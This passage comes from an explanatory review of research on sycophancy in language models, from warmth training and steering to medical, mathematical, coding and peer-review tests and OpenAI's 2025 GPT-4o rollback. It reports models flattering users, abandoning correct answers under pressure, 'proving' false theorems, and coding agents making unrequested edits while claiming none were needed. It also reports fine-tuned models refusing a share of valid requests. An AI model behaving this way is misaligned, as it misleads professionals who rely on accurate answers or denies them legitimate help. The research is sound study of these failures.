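answers from each. The 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, and the 0.1 is the difference in accuracy. If she learned the outcome of only one answer in ten, she would need about 700 from each. Programmers may therefore learn faster than engineers, because a program can fail within minutes while a bracket may take months to crack.

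Repeated use could also make people less careful. Cheng and colleagues found that participants trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. If an engineer checks an assistant less as her trust grows, she will find fewer of its mistakes and think it more reliable than it is.

A study of repeated use would need to follow professionals for months and ask them at intervals to choose between accurate and pleasing answers to new questions in their field. The researchers could tell only some of them how earlier answers had turned out, which would show whether preferences changed because of feedback or simply with time. They would also need to plant some errors themselves, because users can't report the ones they miss.

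## Whether a model can be made warmer without becoming less accurate

The critical review of the engineer's bracket can also be kind: "Your safety margin is generous and the drawing is easy to follow. But the bracket's natural frequency is close to the pump's running speed, so it will probably resonate and crack in service. Could you check that frequency with the pump mounted before you release the design?" This includes the same criticism as the curt version, so a single answer can be both warm and accurate. Training a model to be warmer might still make it less accurate.

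Training a model to be warmer could make it less accurate in two ways. Warmth itself may be the cause, if models have learned from human writing that friendly people avoid contradicting each other. Developers would then have to teach the model to disagree warmly. Or the loss may be a by-product of the method, since further training on any narrow set of answers can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. In that case, better training data should prevent the loss.

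### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher ran the main experiment, published in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They took 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly and had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's answers in a warmer style. According to a preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they instructed GPT-4o to keep every fact, reassure users, validate their feelings and write as if to a trusted friend. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

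To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure how likely each answer was after a phrase such as "My friend said" compared with one such as "The stranger said". Answers scored as warmer if they were relatively more likely after the friend phrases. Human raters also found the trained models warmer than the originals.

The researchers then tested both versions of each model on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions (MedQA) and prompts that invite disinformation. They reworded the medical questions so that the user seemed to be asking about a relative. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers.

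The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised them by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, so the increases of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract must come from particular models and conditions.

In some further tests, the user added a remark about their feelings, what was at stake or their relationship with the model. In others, the user stated a false belief, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London."

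| What the user added | Extra errors after warmth training (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness in particular | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sycophancy accounts for only part of these errors. In the analysis of false beliefs, even when the user expressed no emotion and no belief to agree with, warm models had an error rate 6.8 points higher. Only about four of the 11 points therefore come from extra agreement with the user's mistake.

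The engineer is unlikely to tell the assistant that she is sad, but she did say she was pleased with her design. Mentioning the stakes might not help her either, since such remarks left the gap unchanged.

### Ruling out other causes

Four of the five warm models seem to have kept their abilities but used them less reliably in conversation. To check whether general damage explained the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that the smallest, Llama 8B, lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often, so the training had not broken their safeguards.

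The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. But length accounted for little of the average increase in errors, which fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0 after adjusting for it.

The most informative control trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The changes in their error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. If training on these conversations raised error rates whatever the style, the cold models' error rates should have risen too. But the cold style isn't neutral, and its directness may make a model more accurate. The gap between warm and cold models would then overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy.

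The researchers also told the same three models to be warm, without further training. Accuracy often fell, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. When false beliefs were present, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Instructions don't change a model's parameters, so forgetting can't explain these losses. The losses are good evidence that warmth, at least as defined in these instructions, can reduce accuracy.

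That definition includes validating a user's feelings, which is close to validating the user's beliefs. A model told only to be polite might behave differently.

The study is also only indirect evidence about preference tuning. The models were trained to imitate rewritten answers, and no rater chose between a warm answer and an accurate one. Voters seem to give tone little weight when answers are equal in length and formatting, so preference tuning may add less warmth than this training did. All five models date from 2024, and the tests used short questions with known answers, unlike a design review.

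### Training without a change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, challenged the study using a control it had lacked. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the original answers. They trained separate copies of the models on warm rewrites of those answers, and other copies on rewrites whose tone suited the request. The table shows their results, averaged over the three models.

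| Change in score (percentage points) | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone suited to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| TriviaQA | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| MedQA | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

The models lost about six points whether or not the answers were warm. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, which consist mainly of single factual questions.

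This is a serious objection for small models. Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and it was the only model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control only on larger models, so they can't tell how much of Llama 8B's loss came from warmth.

The objection is weaker for larger models. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gave their models more opportunity to lose knowledge. They also posed the TruthfulQA and MedQA questions as multiple choice, the format in which the earlier study found little damage. A warm model may still pick the right answer from a list but soften or abandon it when writing to a person. A general loss of knowledge also doesn't easily explain why warm models did especially badly with sad users, when happiness and anger made no significant difference.

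Their control is also flawed, because a model had rewritten the warm answers but not the original ones. If rewriting also made the answers clearer or more accurate, it could have hidden a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. A fairer test would use the same model to rewrite every answer in warm, neutral and cold styles, train small and large models on each version, and mark their free-text answers.

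Shi and colleagues also questioned the GPT-2 measure of warmth. They showed people pairs of answers to the same question and asked how empathetic each one was. The GPT-2 measure gave the higher score to the answer people found more empathetic only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so it is a poor way to compare individual answers. But human raters had separately confirmed that the *Nature* study's models became warmer, so the study's main result doesn't depend on this measure.

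### Training for both qualities

If unsuitable data cause much of the loss, more suitable data should reduce it. Shi and colleagues built a smaller set of 4,803 examples from collections that resembled their tests, and trained the same three models on warm answers. Averaged over TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, scores fell by only about half a point. However, some of the training examples came from the same collections as the test questions, which made it easier for the models to maintain their scores.

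The models may also have lost less accuracy because they gained less warmth. The first round of warm training raised Llama's score on CounselBench, a test of answers to mental-health questions, by 0.81. Training on the smaller set raised Llama's score by 0.14 and lowered Qwen's by 0.39. Other automated judges usually rated the models trained on warm answers as more empathetic than the originals, but often by small margins.

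Indiscriminate warmth, however, does seem to make models less honest under pressure. Shi and colleagues used a test called MASK, which checks whether models stand by what they believe when a prompt pushes them to assert something else. After warm training on the smaller set, all three models scored 9 to 23 points lower. The researchers also trained other copies to be direct about mathematics, firm with mistaken users, professional about medicine and warm only about emotional problems. These scored 7 to 29 points higher than the copies that were warm about everything. Both versions answered the same prompts, so the style of the answers probably made the difference.

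The researchers also tried reinforcement learning with a reward based mainly on empathy, which is closer to preference tuning. Qwen2.5-7B's CounselBench score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty score fell from 26% to 20%. Its mathematics and TruthfulQA scores didn't change, and its MedQA score rose by two points. This was one run of one small model, and the reward gave no credit for correct facts. Both groups of researchers suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but neither tried it.

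Another approach is to give the model examples of people being warm without giving in. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) paired disagreeable users with warm, calming answers. Four small models became warmer and complied with fewer harmful requests, but their general knowledge scores fell modestly. Refusing a harmful request is easier than spotting an engineer's mistake, so this is only weak evidence that the approach would preserve accuracy.

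### Changing a trait inside the model

Researchers can also adjust a model's manner as it writes, without retraining it. In activation steering, they record the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each word, on warm and cold examples. They then add the average difference to its activations:

new activation = old activation + α × (warm average − cold average)

A larger α pushes the model harder towards warmth. But two traits may lie in similar directions, so changing one also changes the other.

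Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found this overlap between warmth and sycophancy in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They measured how often the model favoured the sycophantic or the warm option in multiple-choice questions.

| Adjustment | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
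| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, with overlapping directions | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the directions separated | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Adding warmth didn't make the model more sycophantic, although its sycophancy was already at 85%, which left little room for an increase. Reducing sycophancy made the model much colder. To change one trait without changing the other, the researchers then converted the activations to coordinates in which each trait has its own axis. This recovered nearly half of the lost warmth. The table doesn't cover factual accuracy, so the method might still introduce errors.

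A model can be steered away from sycophancy and still agree with most true statements. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), steering cut sycophantic agreement to 33%, while the model still agreed with 78% of correct statements on hard facts. Doubling the steering strength reduced these figures to 9% and 72%, but at four times the original strength the output began to break down.

Excessive praise seems easier to separate from agreement than some other parts of a pleasing manner. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the direction for excessive praise was almost perpendicular to the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement. A developer might therefore be able to remove the praise from a bracket review without changing its verdict.

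The link between agreeableness and sycophancy also varies between models. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), researchers had 13 models play characters who differed in agreeableness. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. The other four did not show this link, and in one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, greater agreeableness was moderately associated with less sycophancy.

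### Asking for both

Making a model slightly warmer may barely reduce its accuracy. Shi and colleagues compared a prompt that banned pleasantries with one that asked for a polite, approachable tone. The polite prompt raised the CounselBench score from 3.47 to 3.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.67 to 3.91 for GPT-4o-mini. Neither model did worse on TruthfulQA or MedQA, though GPT-4o-mini lost two points in mathematics. But when they used the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study, Llama's score fell from 74% to 58% on TruthfulQA and from 55% to 43% on MedQA.

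In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier with touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The statement BGR quoted gave no figures.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on current models. A simulated user argued with each assistant over five exchanges, repeating requests and appealing to feelings or experience. A judge model scored sycophancy separately from whether the assistant properly acknowledged the user's feelings and circumstances. The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with one that put accuracy first and one that asked for both firmness and warmth.

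| Conversations with a failure | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 27.4% |
| Sycophancy: accuracy prompt | 7.4% | 3.1% |
| Sycophancy: prompt for both | 24.9% | 8.2% |
| Poor acknowledgement: ordinary prompt | 5.5% | 0.9% |
| Poor acknowledgement: accuracy prompt | 41.8% | 15.5% |
| Poor acknowledgement: prompt for both | 0.9% | 0.9% or less |

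The prompt asking for both firmness and warmth made each model much less sycophantic without making it colder. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash showed the same pattern. Current models can therefore be firmer and still considerate when a prompt tells them how. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote this prompt to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

The accuracy prompt still prevented more sycophancy in all four models. That might not justify a cold reply to someone in distress, but an engineer checking a bracket might reasonably choose the accuracy prompt, since she needs the warning about resonance more than she needs sympathy.

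## What agreeable answers cost in medicine, mathematics, software and research

In most tests of sycophancy on professional work, researchers first check that a model can answer a question correctly, then add a false premise, an objection or a claim of expertise, and count how often the answer gets worse. The first check lets them distinguish sycophancy from lack of knowledge.

### Medical requests with a false premise

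Tylenol is a brand name for acetaminophen, so nobody can truthfully explain why one is safer than the other. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave five models, all now old, 50 requests that treated a drug's generic and brand names as different medicines. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B did best, but refused only 21. The researchers' earlier work had shown that the models could match such names almost perfectly, so ignorance can't explain the results.

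Small changes to the prompt made the models refuse far more often. When the prompt said that the model could refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 requests and GPT-4 refused 32. When it also told them to recall the facts about the drugs, each refused 47 and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. The models had the knowledge but did not use it without prompting. Chen and colleagues point out that this remedy doesn't scale, because someone has to know in advance which fact to ask for. A nurse who knew that the two drugs were the same would not have made the request.

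Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 false requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training set, refusals rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o-mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama. The models also refused more false requests on other subjects, such as writers and their pseudonyms, and their general test scores barely changed. But of 20 valid requests, the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance, since the models explained their refusals. A clinician might disagree if an assistant turned down a quarter or more of her valid requests, although 20 requests are too few for a reliable rate.

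Chen and colleagues blame helpfulness training, but they did not compare the models before and after preference tuning. The users in these requests also expressed no opinion for a model to flatter. The models may simply have learned to follow instructions, which they can learn from example answers as well as from raters.

Newer models may correct a false premise without making the correction prominent. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 had addressed a patient's false assumption. In three, the correction took up 5% of the text or less. For example, when a patient asked how to judge whether a dangerous diet was working, a model might warn against the diet and then explain what to monitor. A test that checks only for a correction would count such answers as successes.

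### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions and then disputed their answers. The mildest of the four kinds of challenge simply contradicted the model, and the others added a claim of expertise, then an argument, then an invented citation. The models changed between right and wrong in 58.2% of cases, and the researchers counted all of these changes as sycophancy. But the models went from wrong to right in 43.5% of all cases and from right to wrong in only 14.7%.

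Combining right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes in one total hides whether the changes helped. Suppose two models each start with 50 right answers out of 100. If one changes all its right answers to wrong ones and the other corrects all its wrong answers, both change half their answers, but the first ends with none right and the second with all 100.

The 14.7% also makes the harm look smaller than it was, because it is a share of all cases, including those in which the model had no right answer to lose. At least 43.5% of cases must have started with a wrong answer, so at most 56.5% started with a right one. The challenges therefore overturned at least

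14.7 / 56.5 ≈ 26%

of the right answers.

A model can also correct a wrong answer without using good judgement. If a user says only "You're wrong" and the model gives in, it might have given in just as easily when it was right. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SycEval for treating such a change the same as a correction that follows a valid argument. They also note that SycEval misses unearned praise when the answer stays correct.

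SycEval was one of the three tests that Yang and colleagues ran after each stage of training, using 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions.

| Right answers turned wrong | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning to predict text | 65.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| After imitating example answers | 53.4% | 60.5% | 50.9% |
| After preference tuning | 48.0% | 63.8% | 45.1% |
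| Final model | 42.6% | 67.9% | 45.7% |

Preference tuning made two of the three models better at keeping right answers and made OLMo 3 slightly worse. The text-prediction models did worst, although they often produced garbled answers that the researchers had to filter out. But Yao and colleagues had found that such models mostly kept their right answers when asked "Are you sure?". SycEval's challenges are stronger because they can include arguments and citations, so a model could pass one test and fail the other.

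The imitation stage did not always help. After an extra, intermediate stage of training, SmolLM3 lost right answers only 24.5% of the time, but training it to imitate example answers then more than doubled that rate. In this family, the developers' chosen examples did more damage than the preference data.

### Users who claim expertise

Cardiologists are right about the heart more often than other people are, so some deference to a user who says "I am a cardiologist" is sensible. It becomes a problem if the model stops correcting the cardiologist's mistakes.

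In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models, none of them from 2026, on 500 medical questions. The researchers kept only cases where the model's first answer was right. The user then made a false claim, speaking as a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson. Models gave in to physicians 9.0% of the time and to laypeople 5.1% of the time. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, the researchers estimate that claiming to be a physician multiplied the odds of giving in by 2.62.

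Models varied widely in how often they gave in. GPT-OSS-120B gave in to physicians 0.5% of the time, while a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers did so 20.8% of the time. Models did not always defer more to people with more expertise. Medical students were more persuasive than nurses, and two of the models gave in to students more often than to physicians.

Missing knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. Ping and colleagues kept only cases that began with a right answer, and in half of the trials they also put the verified answer in the model's instructions. Models still gave in to 6.3% of challenges when they had the verified answer, compared with 7.8% when they didn't.

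In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.7-plus, and the older GPT-4o on 308 exam-style cases with five possible answers. The prompt described the case and said that a clinician had chosen a particular answer. Only the clinician's rank varied.

| | GPT-4o | Qwen3.7-plus | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
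| Adopted a medical student's wrong answer | 5.9% | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| Adopted a specialist's wrong answer | 16.7% | 9.9% | 14.9% |
| Accuracy without any opinion | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy when a specialist was right | 81.5% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
| Accuracy when a specialist was wrong | 64.9% | 70.9% | 74.9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 was therefore over twice as likely to adopt a wrong answer from a specialist as from a student. But it also gained more from a specialist who was right than it lost from one who was wrong. A specialist's opinion improves its accuracy on average if the specialist is right more often than

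5.9 / (8.8 + 5.9) ≈ 40%

of the time, where 8.8 and 5.9 are the gain and the loss in percentage points. The threshold is 39% for GPT-4o and 44% for Qwen3.7-plus. Real specialists should easily exceed this, although their mistakes are probably more plausible than the test's wrong options, and so harder for a model to reject.

However, average accuracy is the wrong standard for a second opinion, which is most useful when the first opinion is wrong. In the experiment, being given a specialist's wrong answer lowered Claude Sonnet 5's chance of answering correctly from about 81% to 75%. A cardiologist checking her diagnosis could avoid this loss by asking for the model's diagnosis before giving her own.

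A persuasive argument affected GPT-4o's answers much more than the clinician's rank did. Zhu and colleagues told the model that it was wrong and proposed another answer, sometimes adding the clinician's authority, a supporting argument or both. GPT-4o had itself written the arguments for wrong answers, after the researchers told it those answers were correct.

| What supported the proposed answer | Right answers turned wrong | Wrong answers turned right |
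|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An argument | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Both | 38.7% | 97.8% |

GPT-4o accepted sound arguments far more often than invented ones, so it could partly tell them apart. But experts who make mistakes usually have reasons for them, so the risk in practice may be closer to the 31 or 39% in the lower rows than to the 4% for authority alone.

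Ping and colleagues found that invented evidence had the opposite effect. When users disputed an answer and cited a made-up journal article, the rate of giving in fell from 8.7% to 6.6%, and to 5.7% when they cited made-up guidelines. The models' written reasoning showed that they examined such evidence more closely after they had answered. A bare citation may raise doubt about whether the source exists, while an argument about the patient's symptoms gives a model specific details to accept.

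A claim of expertise doesn't make every kind of challenge more persuasive. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the same objection to GPT-4o ten times, the model abandoned a correct diagnosis at some point in 22.7% of cases when the user merely disagreed, but in only 9.7% when the user claimed to be a physician and 8.3% when the user claimed to be a senior physician.

Models also respond to evidence that an expert is reliable. When the prompt said that a physician had been right in all nine previous cases, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 69.5% of the physician's corrections to its mistakes, up from 32.2% when the prompt gave no record. It also gave up 11.1% of its right answers, up from 1.6%. A perfect record is a good reason to listen, but the model's only evidence of it was the statement in the prompt. A statement in the prompt could just as easily make GPT-4o keep its answers. When three physicians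 agreed on a wrong answer, GPT-4o gave up 22.0% of its right answers, but only 0.7% when the prompt added that a clinical guideline, which GPT-4o was not shown, supported the model's answer.

Tests with medical images produced higher failure rates. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* reports that, on a test called EchoBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 46% of trials and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Models failed most often when the user claimed to be a senior physician. Some models built for medicine failed over 95% of the time, but some of those failures happened because the models had lost the ability to follow instructions, not because they were sycophantic.

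None of these experiments compared a model before and after preference tuning. In the earlier study by Yao and colleagues, a professor's claim already swayed text-prediction models more than an unreliable stranger's, which suggests that some deference to expertise comes from human writing. Tuning could still strengthen that deference.

### Proofs of false theorems

*BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions so that the statement to be proved was false. For example, one altered problem asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has no nonreal root, when the original asked for a proof that it has one. GPT-5-mini drafted the changes, and an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist refined them and discarded the obvious ones, leaving 504 problems. The only pressure on the model was the request for a proof. A model failed if it produced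 a "proof" without noticing the flaw. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers, and agreed with human labels 95% of the time.

All ten models tested date from 2025. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29.0% of the false statements. The rate was 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 43.4% for Grok 4 and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

To find out how much of this came from lack of ability, Petrov and colleagues also gave the models the original, true versions. They then split the proof problems by whether the model had solved the original.

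| False statements "proved" | Original solved | Original not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |

GPT-5 failed less than half as often on problems it could solve as on those it couldn't, so ability matters, and models that are better at mathematics might do better on this test. But GPT-5 still accepted about a fifth of the false statements whose true versions it could prove, which ignorance doesn't easily explain.

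Deference to the user may not explain these failures either. In another experiment, the researchers made it look as if the model itself had proposed the false theorem, then asked for a proof. Failure rates rose by as much as 15.6 percentage points. If deference were the main cause, the rates should have fallen, because the statement was no longer the user's. A simpler explanation is that competition problems almost always ask for proofs of true statements, so a model trained on them learns to respond as if a proof exists. Training on answers that a program can check could teach this behavior even if no rater preferred agreement. Petrov and colleagues did not test models at different stages of training, so they can't rule out a contribution from preference tuning.

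Telling models to check the statement first helped, and DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34.1 points. But most of the gain came from answers that proved the original theorem without saying the user's version was false. A mathematician who overlooked the substitution might then use the false statement in her own work.

Petrov and colleagues also trained the small model Qwen3-4B on examples of good answers to false statements, but its failure rate fell only from 55.6% to 51.0%. In medicine, by contrast, 300 examples were enough to make small models refuse nearly every false request about cancer drugs. Those models could already identify the drug names and only had to use that information. A model that can't work out why a theorem is false needs better mathematical ability as well as a stronger tendency to object.

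### Unneeded changes to working code

An assistant that edits files can act on a user's mistake without saying it agrees. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), users complained about code that already worked. Depending on the model, coding agents responded to 56 to 80% of these complaints by editing the source files. The edits wasted time and sometimes broke working code, even when the agent had not conceded that the user was right.

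The proposed remedy is for the agent to record, before replying to a complaint, which claims about the code it has tested. It can then ask the user for a case in which the code fails. This reduced the share of mistaken complaints that led to unnecessary edits to between 23 and 50%. Gemini 3.8 Flash also completed 14 of 20 tasks, up from 11, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

Two simpler methods that made agents firmer in general worked less well. Agents using them treated unfinished code as if it had already passed its tests. When users reported real bugs midway through a task, these agents left more than half of the bugs unfixed.

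*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) examined how agents respond to repeated requests to refactor code (reorganise it without changing what it does). No model declined in the first few rounds, and even the most restrained agents made changes that added up to about eight times the size of the original code before they first declined. Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to declare the work finished on one set of tasks, but on another set it edited the code in 71.7% of the rounds in which it had said no change was needed.

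Claude Opus 4.8 added 42 structural elements to the average codebase and removed only seven. These edits burden software engineers, because someone has to review them and maintain whatever gets merged. Claude would have seemed commendably firm in a test that covered only its replies and not its edits.

It is unclear whether preference tuning causes this. Developers train coding agents to carry out requests and pass tests, and an agent that has learned to respond to every message with an edit would behave the same way even if no rater had ever rewarded agreement. These experiments also begin with existing code, so they don't show whether an agent would object to a flawed plan before writing any code, which would be closer to the engineer's request for a review of her bracket.

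### Inflated reviews of research

Language models tend to rate research papers more generously than experts do. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) grouped papers by the score that one randomly chosen human reviewer had given them, then compared the other human reviews with reviews written entirely by language models. The models' scores for soundness, presentation and contribution were substantially higher in every group. Their scores also barely rose from the weakest papers to the strongest, so a high score gave an author little evidence that the paper was good.

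When a model gives weak and strong papers similar scores, it can appear to inflate the scores of weak papers while rating strong ones accurately. If it gives almost every paper 7 out of 10, a paper that experts rate at 4 gains three points, while one they rate at 8 loses one. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found a similar pattern, with less inflation for papers that human reviewers scored 7 or above.

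Model reviewers can also be too harsh. *LLM-REVal* (2025) identified papers that they kept scoring low through several rounds of simulated revision. Human reviewers had given these papers scores of around 5 out of 10, and a leading machine-learning conference had accepted one of them. In the same study, people compared 15 pairs in which model reviewers had scored a machine-written paper far above a human-written one. They preferred the human-written paper 56.7% of the time and the machine-written one 33.3%. Much of the models' error may therefore come from their criteria for good research rather than from a tendency to avoid criticism.

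Researchers may still like this feedback. *Prestige over merit* (2025) summarises earlier work in which models' comments overlapped only modestly with human reviewers' comments, and the models' quality scores correlated only weakly with human judgements. Most of the researchers surveyed still found the comments helpful. They could be right, since the comments may cover problems that human reviewers missed, but the researchers' approval doesn't show that the comments improved the papers.

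Inflated scores in peer review are not clearly sycophancy, because the model is not writing to please the paper's author. These comparisons also did not include models from before preference tuning. An experiment by Sharma and colleagues gives clearer evidence of flattery, since models praised the same text more when the user claimed to have written it. A researcher who asks about her own draft could get both inflated scores and flattery. Presenting the draft as someone else's might reduce the flattery, but it wouldn't help the model tell a weak paper from a strong one.

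## What happened in deployed assistants

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that had done well in tests with a small group of them. For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They describe a user who jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told that it "has potential". OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days after the release began. It published a short explanation that week and a longer one on 2 May.

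### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI combines many small changes into each update, often after testing them separately. According to its account of 2 May, the April update changed how the model learned from user feedback, how it used its memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

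Several small changes can together have a large effect when candid and flattering answers have similar scores. Suppose the combined reward scores a candid answer 0.25 points above a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.15. If the starting model writes the two equally often, ideal tuning with β at 0.25 produces flattery 27% of the time before the changes, 40% after any one of them, and 69% after all three. Each change could look harmless when tested alone, especially if nobody measured flattery.

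OpenAI's release process tested mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, with generally good results, but it had no test for sycophancy. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on some users. According to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Choosing HH for this reason was a form of best-of-N selection among whole models. If one candidate flatters more than the others and users like flattery, users will tend to prefer it in such a test.

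Before the release, OpenAI's specialists in model behaviour also tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check", and some thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts describe a warning, though they differ on how clear it was.

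OpenAI released the update despite the specialists' objections because the users who tried it had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call" and conceded that the specialists had noticed something its tests and metrics missed. However, the specialists were language model designers, not doctors or engineers, and they objected to the model's manner, not to errors in its answers.

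The A/B test could also have hidden a loss to professional users, because OpenAI looks at aggregate results. Suppose a tenth of the users in a test are professionals. A new version makes them 5 percentage points less likely to return but makes everyone else 2 points more likely to. The overall return rate then changes by

0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = +1.3 points

and the new version wins. Neither of OpenAI's accounts breaks the results down by profession.

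### The rollback and the uncertain cause

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the hidden instructions that come before a conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. The next day it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which it described as more balanced. But Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company kept that version because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Some professionals may have been better off as a result, since they kept a more capable assistant even though it flattered them.

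OpenAI could not say how much each change had contributed, and called its diagnosis an "early assessment". It first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases. OpenAI could have isolated the effect of the thumbs reward by retraining the model without it and changing nothing else, but its accounts mention no such test.

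It is also unclear how most users felt about the update. People in the A/B test liked HH, while the complaints after the release came from the most vocal users. People who enjoyed the flattery at first may have tired of it, or the complaints may have come from a minority who would have disliked it from the start. OpenAI did not publish approval ratings from the days when everyone had the update, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

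### GPT-5 and the cost of flattering less

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. This resembles the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. On a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests of the fast model, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

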